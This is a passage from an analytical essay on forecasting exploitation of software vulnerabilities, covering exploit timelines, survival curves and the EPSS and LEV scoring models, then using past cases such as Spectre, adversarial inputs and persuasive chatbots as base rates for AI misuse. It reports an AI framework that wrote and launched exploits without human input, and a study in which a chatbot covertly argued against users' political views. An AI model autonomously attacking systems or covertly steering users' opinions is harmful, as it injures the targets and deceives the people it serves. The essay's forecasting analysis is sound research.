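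These figures also measure when exploit code was published, not when it was used in attacks. Estimates of publication time vary widely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public proof of concept, while Householder found 2 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's system relies mainly on one exploit archive and on messaging channels, so it does not record when code appeared earlier elsewhere.

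Mandiant's averages are sensitive to decisions about a handful of flaws. In the 2021–22 sample, seven flaws had no patch, and the analysts capped their timelines at the end of the year. Without that cap, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32. This 12-day difference came from how the analysts treated 3% of the sample, and it is as large as the whole reported improvement on the previous period.

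The 2023 figure may depend even more on such a decision. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* says that the 5-day average leaves out 15 flaws with unusually long waits, and that including them raises it to 47 days. If so, the average for all flaws rose from 2021–22 to 2023. But the 47 is doubtful, because the article also says that only two waits exceeded six months. For flaws disclosed in 2023 and analysed in October 2024, 15 long waits, with only two over six months, could raise the average to little more than 30 days. Even that would be about the same as the 32 days of the previous period, so much of the drop to 5 days could be due to the exclusion.

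The 2025 estimate is also sensitive to outliers. If it is based on about 127 flaws, Google's count for that year, adding three flaws first exploited 300 days after their patches would raise the average from −7 days to about zero.

The extremes partly reflect real differences in how hard flaws are to exploit. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023 with the same near-maximum severity score. Attackers began using the first, in a payment plugin for the website software WordPress, the day after an exploit became public. Attacks on the second, in network devices made by Fortinet, began almost three months after exploit code became public. The Fortinet flaw was complicated to exploit, and the devices had several layers of protection. Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the start of attacks, and thought that difficulty and the flaw's value to attackers mattered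 more.

This difference matters for forecasts about AI. If models make difficult exploits much easier to develop, the slow cases should speed up most, while flaws that attackers already exploit within a day can't speed up much. The mean time to exploitation would then fall sharply, and the median might hardly move. To detect the change, analysts should look at the slowest quarter of n-days as well as the typical one.

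### When the date belongs to a catalogue

Attackers rarely disclose when they began exploiting a flaw, so analysts use whatever dated evidence they can find. For 2,401 of the 3,756 flaws in CIRCL's data, the earliest evidence of exploitation is a catalogue listing. Only 875 have a first-hand observation, nearly all from decoy computers run by the security organisation Shadowserver. Decoys give better dates than listings, but they record only attempts against themselves, and only once they are running.

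Catalogues sometimes add old flaws in bulk. CISA's catalogue listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, its first day. An import of Shadowserver's history added 324 on 14 October 2023, and CIRCL's system imported 2,523 entries from another catalogue, Previdian, on 19 June 2026. Of CIRCL's exploitation dates, 1,041 fall on days with bulk additions like these. Those dates mark when a catalogue opened or somebody copied its contents, often years after the attacks began.

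Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded these 1,041 dates before calculating the 298-day median. This removed the most obvious errors, but most of the remaining dates are still listing dates. A flaw may be listed a day or a year after the first attack, and the record doesn't show which. If a listing date is accurate, exploitation had begun by then, so the true median is probably shorter than 298 days.

Bad dates can also make exploitation look faster than it was. In 375 of Previdian's entries, the listing date matched the CVE's publication time to the second, evidently because the catalogue had filled in a missing date automatically. Treating these as real listing dates would have increased the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157, in most cases by a fraction of a second. Accepting such dates would also misleadingly move a tracker's median closer to zero.

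Even two measurements that both use listing dates can disagree. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell in 2025. It describes exploitation as happening in days, not weeks, whereas CIRCL's median is most of a year. Rapid7 looked at newly disclosed, severe flaws, while CIRCL includes flaws that had been public for many years before anyone recorded an attack.

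Patch dates have a similar problem. Where CIRCL had usable dates for both the patch and the evidence of exploitation and could put them in order, the patch came first for 307 flaws and second for 59. For those 59, the median delay was 7.6 days. In most of these cases, the delay runs from a catalogue listing to a fix from a software distributor such as Red Hat. The attacks may have begun well before the listing, so the delay may understate how long users had no protection. It may also overstate it, because the original developers may have released a fix well before the distributor did. Nobody knows which error is larger.

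### Flaws that nobody has watched for long enough

Analysts can already see exploitation that began seven years after a flaw was disclosed in 2018, but they have at most a year of evidence for a flaw disclosed in December 2025. Any late exploitation of the newer flaw has not happened yet, so it is missing from the average. A chart of average time to exploit by year of disclosure will therefore tend to slope downwards towards the present even if attackers get no faster.

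The effect can be large. A quarter of the n-days in Mandiant's 2021–22 sample took more than six months to be exploited. When Mandiant published its −7-day estimate in March 2026, the flaws of late 2025 were only a few months old, so exploitation that slow could not yet have been observed. In CIRCL's data, a quarter of the intervals are longer than 1,317 days, and no flaw disclosed in 2025 is yet that old.

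A survival curve can account for flaws with no recorded attack, just as it accounts for patients who are still alive at the end of a medical study. The curve shows the share of flaws that remain unexploited at each age. A flaw with no recorded attack stays in the calculation for as long as analysts have watched it and then drops out, so it is counted neither as exploited nor as permanently safe.

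Suppose analysts follow 1,000 flaws, of which 600 became public a year ago and 400 became public 30 days ago. Attackers exploit 20 of the 1,000 within 30 days of disclosure, and 12 of those 20 are from the older group. They exploit another 28 of the older flaws during the rest of the year.

- In the first 30 days, 980 of 1,000 flaws, or 98%, survive.
- The analysts can follow only the 588 surviving older flaws beyond that point. Of these, 560, or about 95.2%, last until the end of the year.
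- The chance of surviving the whole year is 98% × 95.2%, or about 93.3%. The chance of exploitation within a year is therefore about 6.7%.

Dividing the 48 exploited flaws by 1,000 gives 4.8%, which understates the share exploited within a year because 400 of the flaws have not yet been observed for a full year. This method also overstates how quickly attackers act, since it puts 20 of the 48 exploitations, or 42%, in the first 30 days. The survival curve estimates that 2% of flaws are exploited within 30 days and 6.7% within a year, which puts 30% of the year's exploitations in the first 30 days.

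Analysts usually divide time into short intervals and calculate 1 − d/n for each, where n is the number of unexploited flaws still under observation and d is the number that attackers exploit in that interval. Multiplying these terms gives the share of flaws still unexploited. Because attackers use zero-days before disclosure, analysts can start the curve below 100% on the day of disclosure, so that the initial drop shows the share of flaws already under attack.

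A survival curve does not correct for wrong dates or for attacks that nobody noticed. It also assumes that newer flaws will behave like older ones once they reach the same age, which is what people dispute when they argue about acceleration. Analysts can avoid this assumption by drawing a separate curve for each year's flaws and comparing the years only at ages that all the flaws have reached. For example, they can compare the share exploited within 90 days.

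### Whether AI caused the decline

Most of the reported decline happened before AI models could have caused it. Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. By 2023 the average was 5 days, a drop of 58 days out of the 70 between the first and latest figures. Models of that period were weak at exploiting flaws unless they had specially built tools.

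TechTarget reports that among the flaws Rapid7 reviewed for 2022, the median time to exploitation was already one day. Attackers had exploited 56% of those flaws within seven days of disclosure, up from roughly 50% for 2021 and 30% for 2020. Rapid7 chose which flaws to include, so these numbers don't represent all exploited flaws, but they do show that very fast exploitation was common before attackers had capable AI models.

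Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, did not attribute the 2025 figures to AI either. Kutscher writes that attackers were using AI to speed up parts of their work, but that the firm doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

The evidence for 2026 is different. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Mascellino (2026) gives the main figures in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*: attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, and much of that increase came from a jump to 22 in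 August.

Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. This increase accounts for most of the overall growth. Google's researchers said it was "possible" that attackers were using AI to analyse patches and published code and so turn known flaws into attacks quickly.

An increase in disclosures probably explains part of the rise. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. This implies an average of about 7,600 a month over that period, about 50% more than in January, but exploited n-days grew considerably faster than that.

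These counts understate the increase because the 2026 figure covers a shorter period. The 141 exploited flaws counted for 2026 became public and came under attack within the same eight months, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, while the 127 for 2025 cover a full year. The total for the flaws of early 2026 will grow as attackers exploit more of them.

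Much of Google's data on AI concerns how researchers discover flaws. Half of the flaws Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical systems. AI could therefore increase the number of attacks without making attackers faster, because researchers who use it disclose more of the flaws that attackers want.

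These effects are hard to separate in Google's main example. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days. That is not unusually fast compared with Rapid7's 2022 sample, where the median was one day. The AI belonged to the researchers, and Google's account doesn't establish that the attackers used any. Google called the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

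*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a more sceptical view of attackers' gains from a VulnCheck researcher, who said in July that AI was for now helping people to find flaws more than to exploit them. Four months later, Google and Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). That case shows that AI can do this in real attacks, but not how many of the additional n-day attacks involved AI.

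Mandiant's headline average could rise even if attackers were exploiting patched flaws faster, because each n-day adds a positive number to the average and n-days are a growing share of exploited flaws. In Google's monthly figures, that share grew from about 24% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. To find out whether AI is shortening the time to exploitation, analysts would need to track n-days separately from zero-days, date the first observed attack on each, and compare flaws from different years at the same age.

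## Predicting which flaws will be exploited

A forecaster has to ask whether attackers will use a new flaw at all before asking how soon. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the share of comparable flaws that attackers have used in the past.

### How rare exploitation is

Attackers are known to have tried to exploit about 6% of published flaws. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) counted 13,807 such flaws among the 237,687 published by May 2024, and the share had been fairly steady for years. The research firm Cyentia Institute produced the study with FIRST, the association of security response teams that hosts EPSS. In 2026 Empirical Security, which now builds EPSS, reported more than 19,000 known exploited flaws, about 6% of the 318,000 that EPSS scores.

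CISA's catalogue gives a much lower figure. Heaton (2026), in *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"*, found 1,733 catalogued flaws among 400,837 published ones, or 0.4%. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), CISA lists a flaw only if it matters to US government systems or critical infrastructure and has a fix or workaround. Cyentia counted every flaw for which a sensor had recorded an attempt, including attempts on machines that didn't have the flaw. The sensors also missed some exploited flaws, recording attempts on only 705 of the 1,117 then in CISA's catalogue. A base rate therefore means little without a description of who collected the data and what they counted.

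Most exploited flaws are used against few organisations. Cyentia looked at more than 100,000 organisations and found that half of all exploited flaws were never used against more than about one in 4,600 of them. Only 4.5% were used against more than one in ten. That 4.5% is about 620 flaws, or one in 380 of the 237,687 published. Exploitation also stops and starts. Sensors had detected exploitation of half of the exploited flaws within the previous week, but had detected none for a quarter of them in more than a year. A first recorded exploitation is therefore weak evidence that widespread exploitation will follow.

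### How EPSS makes a forecast

EPSS replaces the single base rate with a separate estimate for each flaw. It predicts whether a sensor belonging to one of its data partners will record an attempt to exploit the flaw, successful or not, in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version in detail and explains that 30 days matches most companies' patching cycles.

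The sensors are mainly decoy computers and intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise supplied the data for version 3. For each flaw, the builders recorded whether any of the four had reported an attempt to exploit it each day. Between July 2016 and December 2022 they collected 6.4 million daily records of attempts, covering 12,243 flaws.

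The model also needs information that might predict those attempts. Version 3 used 1,477 inputs, and *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 1,400 signals, updated daily. The inputs include whether exploit code is public, whether common hacking tools can test for the flaw, how often people mention it on social media, who made the software, what an attacker could do with the flaw, and how old it is. Public exploit code was the most influential category in version 3, though the most influential single input was the number of references in the flaw's CVE record.

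EPSS combines the inputs with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether exploit code is public and, if so, whether an attacker can use the flaw remotely. Flaws with the same answers receive the same adjustment to their score. One tree makes large errors, so training adds a second tree to reduce them, then a third to reduce what is left. Training for version 3 stopped after 65 of these rounds. The trees can capture interactions between inputs that a simple sum would miss. For example, exploit code may matter a great deal for a popular server product but hardly at all for an obscure one.

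EPSS recalculates its scores every day from the latest inputs, so a flaw's score can rise soon after somebody publishes exploit code for it.

### From a spreadsheet to version 5

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) presented the first version of EPSS in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*. The model was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet and used 16 variables to predict whether attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. Attackers exploited 921 of the 25,159 flaws in the data, or 3.7%, all published between June 2016 and June 2018. The share exploited was 16.5% among the 2,212 flaws with published proof-of-concept code, and 37.1% among the 283 with an exploit built into a ready-made attack tool.

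Their model was a logistic regression, which estimates how much each variable multiplies the odds of exploitation when the others stay the same. Published proof-of-concept code multiplied the odds by about 4.5 (e^1.50), and a ready-made exploit multiplied them by a further 7.4 (e^2.00). A flaw with a 5% chance of exploitation would rise to about 19% with the proof of concept and 64% with both. These are associations and may not be causal, since researchers and attackers may be interested in the same flaws. They are still the closest the EPSS papers come to measuring how much more likely exploitation is when a crude demonstration exists. About five in six of the flaws with a public proof of concept had no recorded attack within a year.

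Version 2 switched to boosted trees and shortened the forecast from a year to 30 days, because users were planning their next round of patches. The builders also moved all calculation to a central system. This improved the forecasts, but users could no longer score flaws that were not yet public, which the spreadsheet had allowed.

| Version | Year | Main changes | Test score | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
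| 1 | 2021 | 16 variables, one-year forecast | 0.30 | December 2022 |
| 2 | 2022 | boosted trees, 1,164 inputs, 30-day forecast | 0.43 | December 2022 |
| 3 | 2023 | more exploitation data, 1,477 inputs | 0.78 | December 2022 |
| 4 | 2025 | detections of malware and of attacks on individual computers | 0.514 | May 2026 |
| 5 | 2026 | better tuning, calibration and recognition of exploit code | 0.633 | May 2026 |

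### What the test scores measure

The test scores combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers go on to exploit, and recall is the share of exploited flaws that the model flagged. If a company patched every flaw that version 3 scored at 0.36 or above, it would patch 3.5% of all flaws, with 78.5% precision and 67.8% recall. With a cut-off of 0.088, it would patch 7.3% of flaws and recall would rise to 82%. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. A company that patched everything rated 7 or above would also reach 82% recall, but it would have to patch 58.1% of all flaws.

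To judge a model without choosing a single cut-off, Jacobs and colleagues plotted precision against recall for every possible cut-off and measured the area under the curve. This area is roughly the average of the model's precision at each exploited flaw in its ranking. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws in a set, and the model ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 100% at the first flaw and 50% at the fourth, so the area is about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores the base rate because the flaws it flags are no more likely than others to be exploited.

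Empirical Security's description of its version 5 test fits this measure. Random guessing would score about 0.025, which implies that attackers exploited about 2.5% of the flaws in the test period. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data, an improvement of 23%.

The higher figure for version 3 doesn't show that forecasts have got worse. In December 2022 attackers exploited almost 8,000 of 192,035 published flaws, so even a random ranking would have scored about 0.04. Later versions also have to predict a wider range of attacks, because version 4 added new kinds of detection. A model's age may matter too, since Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over its two years of use, and version 4 was more than a year old when the company compared it with version 5.

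These scores are better evidence about continuing attacks than about new ones, because most of the flaws attacked in any month have been attacked before. The number of flaws with any recorded exploitation rose by about 90 a month, from 12,243 at the end of 2022 to 13,807 in May 2024, whereas attackers exploited almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022 alone. A model can therefore do well on the test mainly by recognising the kinds of flaw that attackers already use. Someone estimating when a new capability will first cause harm would want a separate score for flaws that nobody had yet exploited.

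Calibration is a different test, which checks whether the probabilities are right. For example, attackers should exploit about 10% of the flaws that score 0.10. Jacobs and colleagues found that version 3's forecasts closely matched what happened, with a Brier score of 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the flaw was exploited and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, but they are easy to get when exploitation is rare. Giving every flaw the base rate of 4% would have scored about 0.04 without distinguishing any flaw from another. Version 3 scored less than half of that, which is good but less impressive than 0.0162 seems on its own.

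Precision also depends heavily on which record of exploitation is used to check the scores. For flaws scored at 0.1 or above, the Cyentia Institute found 50% precision when it checked version 3 against sensor data. In 2026, Heaton used the same cut-off but checked the scores against CISA's much shorter catalogue, and found 7.4%. The cut-off caught 74% of the catalogued flaws. That figure probably overstates EPSS's performance, since many of those flaws were in the catalogue long before Heaton looked up their scores, and version 3, at least, used a catalogue listing as an input.

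### From a monthly chance to a yearly one

Suppose 1,000 flaws each have an EPSS score of 0.02. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers will exploit about 20 of them in the next 30 days, but the scores don't show which ones.

A small monthly chance of exploitation adds up over a year, which contains about 12.2 periods of 30 days. If one of these flaws kept a score of 0.02 and the periods were independent, its chance of going unexploited all year would be 0.98^12.2, or about 78%, and its chance of being exploited would be about 22%. Multiplying 2% by 12.2 gives 24%, which is slightly too high because it counts a flaw twice if attackers use it in two periods.

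Mell and Spring used the same reasoning to look backwards. They proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), published by NIST, the US standards agency, which estimates the chance that somebody has already observed exploitation of a flaw. It takes the EPSS score p at the start of each 30-day period since publication and combines them:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The last score counts for less if its period is incomplete. Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin. The flaw's EPSS score stayed near zero for three months, peaked at 0.16 about nine months after publication, and then settled at around 0.05, but the 20 scores together give an LEV of 0.70.

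The calculation is wrong if outcomes tend to repeat, as with an AI model's repeated attempts at one task. If attackers exploit the same 20 flaws out of 1,000 every month, a score of 0.02 for every flaw is perfectly calibrated each month, yet attackers exploit only 2% of the flaws over the year, rather than the 22% expected if the months were independent. Real attacks fall between this case and full independence, but Cyentia's data show a lot of repetition.

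The same error can also repeat from month to month. Mell and Spring warn that the formula could amplify small errors if its assumption of independence is wrong. If EPSS doesn't account for something that makes a flaw hard to exploit, and scores the flaw at 0.02 every month when the true chance is 0.01, the yearly figure will be 22% instead of 11.5%.

Mell and Spring nevertheless present LEV as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, since attackers tend to keep using what works. That is plausible, but it doesn't support the formula, which multiplies the chances that a flaw with no exploitation so far will remain unexploited. If EPSS scores are averages over flaws with and without past attacks, they are too high for those without, and LEV will tend to overestimate.

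LEV's total also seems too high. It implied that observers had seen exploitation of 39,925 of the 273,979 flaws published by January 2025, or 14.6%, more than twice the share in the sensor data. Part of the excess probably arises because the formula treats EPSS version 1 scores, which were forecasts for a whole year, as 30-day forecasts. Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown, because the data needed to test it are not public.

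### Criticisms and the makers' replies

The private data behind EPSS have drawn criticism since at least version 2. CERT/CC (2022), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, objected that even most members of FIRST's EPSS group could not see the data or the code. It added that only about 10% of published flaws had a detection signature, so the sensors could not record exploitation of the rest. The data also depended on which networks the sensors protected, and CERT/CC guessed that these were mostly in ordinary offices. EPSS also gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices.

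The limited coverage of signatures also affects the base rate. If sensors could detect attacks on only 10% of flaws and recorded attacks on about 6%, attackers had tried more than half of the flaws the sensors covered. The share must be much lower among the rest, because people write signatures mainly for flaws they expect attackers to use. Still, 6% is probably closer to a minimum than to the true share of all flaws attacked.

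In their 2023 paper, Jacobs and colleagues accept most of these limits, including that the sensors are poorly suited to industrial and medical equipment and that the data can't separate researchers' tests from real attacks. But they argue that the data are representative of mass exploitation, and that the arrangement lets companies contribute proprietary data to a model whose scores are free to everyone. The data have since broadened. CERT/CC named two suppliers in 2022, and Cyentia thanked eight in 2024. However, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST still does not share the data, model or code, so outsiders cannot repeat the builders' tests.

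Scores can also lag behind attacks. Several inputs, including mentions on social media and a listing in CISA's catalogue, often appear only after someone has noticed exploitation. SupportCandy's score started near zero and rose later, a pattern Mell and Spring describe as very typical. A low score in the first weeks may therefore mean only that little information exists yet.

FIRST replies, in answers that Mell and Spring reproduce, that EPSS is meant for flaws with no evidence of exploitation, and that any such evidence should override the score. EPSS's developers tried using the sensors' records of past attacks as an input, but those records predicted future attacks so strongly that the model gave low scores to every flaw without such a record, including flaws that attackers might be about to use. Leaving the records out makes EPSS less accurate about continuing attacks but more useful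 for anticipating new ones. Version 3 still used some evidence of exploitation, because it took CISA's listings as an input.

Empirical Security's commercial product, the Empirical Security Global Model, does use past exploitation. In the company's benchmarks for January to May 2026, one of its commercial models flagged 2.6% of flaws and caught 77% of those exploited, with 99.3% precision. At launch, EPSS version 4 had to flag 6% of flaws to catch a similar share, with 47% precision. The use of past exploitation may account for only part of the gap, and the test periods differ. A forecaster could also achieve very high precision by relying on past exploitation and still miss most first attacks.

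Some users also treat EPSS as a complete measure of risk, though it only estimates the chance that a sensor somewhere will record an exploitation attempt. A May 2026 newsletter from Cisco Talos, a security research group, labels EPSS "risk" in a table and describes it as the likelihood that exploitation will happen "to you soon". Half of exploited flaws never reach more than one organisation in 4,600, so a flaw can be almost certain to come under attack somewhere and still be very unlikely to affect a particular company. To judge its risk, the company also has to consider whether it runs the software, whether attackers can reach it, and how much damage they could do. FIRST's own guidance warns against treating EPSS as a full picture of risk.

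### What carries over to AI demonstrations

Forecasts about AI misuse need an outcome as definite as the one EPSS predicts. For example, one could forecast that by 30 June 2027 a government agency or security firm will publish evidence that criminals used an AI-built exploit against an up-to-date web browser. This forecast has a deadline and specifies whose evidence counts.

A forecast about an AI capability also needs a base rate, and earlier AI capabilities are a better source for it than software flaws, although there are far fewer of these capabilities than flaws. The 6% for software flaws is the wrong rate because attackers can choose from hundreds of thousands of flaws and need only a few, so most go unused even when attacks are frequent. By contrast, attackers can apply the ability to write exploits to whichever flaws suit them.

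The forecaster should then revise the estimate whenever there is important new evidence, such as a higher success rate, a fall in cost or the release of a comparable open-weight model. In the Firefox case, the first revision was due within about a month.

Old forecasts are worth keeping so they can be scored. Empirical Security never overwrites its past data, so it can reconstruct what data was available to its commercial model on a given day. An evaluator can keep a similar record in a spreadsheet. If she gives three events chances of 10%, 30% and 80% and only the last one happens, her Brier score is about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% each time. Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone's calibration, but fifty would reveal serious overconfidence.

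Evaluators can't build an equivalent statistical model for AI demonstrations, because there is no large set of past demonstrations with known outcomes to train it on. Even the 16-variable version of EPSS drew on 921 exploited flaws, and version 3 drew on more than 12,000. If evaluators found 20 comparable AI demonstrations and none had led to recorded misuse, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Dividing the 20 cases by cost, success rate and missing defences would leave only one or two in each group.

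Collecting more cases would help less than it might seem. Published flaws have CVE numbers, and sensors can recognise attempts to use some of them. AI demonstrations have no common register, developers may keep them private, and attack records often don't show whether the attacker used AI. Demonstrations from the same model also aren't independent. If the developer withholds the model, none of them is likely to lead to misuse for a while, so a hundred demonstrations from one model are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

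AI may also weaken the patterns EPSS depends on. Public exploit code has been a useful signal partly because writing it took skill and time, which people tended to spend on flaws that mattered. If AI models make such code quick and easy to write, it could appear for many flaws that attackers don't care about. According to Empirical Security (2026), the builders of EPSS trained version 5 partly with Mythos Preview in mind. Retraining can correct for a change in attackers' behaviour, but only after sensors have recorded enough of the new attacks.

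EPSS is directly useful when an AI model builds an exploit for a flaw that is already public, because the flaw's score covers attempts to exploit it whether or not the attacker uses AI.

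## Demonstrations that led to few attacks or late ones

Evaluators looking for precedents for a new demonstration most easily remember the ones that ended in attacks, because journalists and security firms write about attacks and hardly anyone writes a follow-up when nothing happens. Suppose five of 20 demonstrations led to attacks within a year, and a forecaster remembers all five but only three of the other 15. She will estimate the share that led to attacks at five of eight, or about 63%, when the true share is 25%.

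Cases picked because little happened can't supply a base rate either, but they do show what slows attackers down. Estimating a base rate requires listing every comparable demonstration from a given period before looking up what followed.

### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from Intel, AMD and other makers. The flaws affected billions of devices and let a program read memory it should not have access to, which may contain passwords.

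A month later, Virus Bulletin's *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre* (2018) predicted that little malware would ever use either flaw. Reading memory doesn't let attackers run their own code on a machine or open its stored files, so most attackers have little use for it. The article allowed for exceptions, such as a targeted attack on someone whose computer's memory was worth reading repeatedly.

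The public record has matched this forecast for almost nine years, even though working exploits exist. According to SecurityWeek's *Should You Be Concerned About the Recently Leaked Spectre Exploits?*, the security firm Immunity built a Spectre exploit in 2018 for a product it sells to professional testers. By early 2021, copies of that product were circulating on hacker forums, and somebody had uploaded the Spectre exploits to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack.

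The leak helps show whether attackers lacked the skill to use Spectre or had too little to gain from it. If skill had been the obstacle, finished code should have led to attacks, but no wave of them was recorded afterwards. The test is imperfect, because the Linux exploit worked only on an old version of the system with a protection disabled. But Moritz Lipp, one of Spectre's discoverers, told SecurityWeek that attackers could have built such exploits earlier from published proofs of concept. Julien Voisin, who found the uploads, pointed out that there were better ways to gain control of a Linux or Windows machine. The low payoff therefore explains the lack of attacks better than the difficulty does.

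Later checks have found little evidence of Spectre attacks. The vulnerability database GCVE (2018) reproduces CISA's assessment of each flaw. Its record for the first Spectre variant, updated in May 2026, lists exploitation as "none", and its record for the second lists it as "poc", for proof of concept. Cloudflare has reason to worry about such attacks because it runs code from many customers on shared machines. It reported in August 2026 that it had seen no signs of active exploitation in three years.

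Meanwhile, demonstrations of Spectre attacks have improved. According to VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, experts still doubt the threat because the theft is slow and unreliable and the attacker must share a processor with the victim. But cloud customers routinely share processors, and the group showed that someone renting a machine on Google Cloud could find and steal other customers' cryptographic data within hours, using flaws known since January 2018. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the group disclosed another variant in September 2026, which affects web browsers among other software. Recorded use of Spectre remains small, but the difficulty of the attack, one of the reasons for this, has decreased.

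### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image or other data altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers at Google and elsewhere demonstrated the effect on image classifiers in December 2013, and thousands of papers followed. Many of the methods in those papers rely on gradients, which are calculated using the model's internals, and outsiders normally don't have access to those.

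Nine years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reported a search for real cases in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial inputs in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They then obtained data on some 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the few others they examined, the researchers found evasion techniques that criminals had known for decades.

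Their explanation is cost. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that finished first and third used only their own knowledge of phishing. Academic research had paid little attention to what attacks cost. Of 88 papers on such attacks at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a figure in money, and none counted people's time. A classifier is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

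Some supposed attacks are further demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had listed as real-world attacks. In some, academics had tested live systems without malice, and in others, success would not have served a real attacker's goals. Counting such cases as misuse makes the interval between demonstration and attack look much shorter than it was.

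There was apparently still no concrete evidence by May 2026 of attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says so, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. Criminals were evading machine-learning filters throughout the period, so a forecast that they would do this would have been correct unless it had specified the researchers' methods.

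### Persuasive text and persuasive chatbots

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It was unreliable. OpenAI estimated that about half its samples were reasonable on topics common in its training data. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released it in stages. When it published the full version that November, it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

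In May 2024, more than five years after the first announcement, OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns that had used its much stronger later models. None had gained much of an audience by using them. The delay partly reflects limited reporting, because anybody could run GPT-2 privately after November 2019 and OpenAI could not see what they did with it. Still, the outcome suggests that getting people to read and believe propaganda was a bigger obstacle than producing it, since propagandists could already write text or pay others to.

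In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much of a chatbot's persuasive power remains in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states a custom-built chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of these other users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

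Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. The covert estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points), but on a more sensitive scale the covert effect was also much smaller, about a tenth of the open one.

Part of the reason is that the argument seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even for people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only about a fifth of that of an open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained exchange.

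A company could push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. People in the covert group already rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. In May 2025, people easily noticed when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about South African politics into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

The experiment used a restrained instruction and did not retrain the models to be more persuasive, so a determined company might achieve a larger effect. The 21-point result is also relevant to misuse because it applies to anyone who can get voters to discuss an issue with a chatbot, and campaigns have some experience in getting voters to engage.

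### Laboratory help for novices

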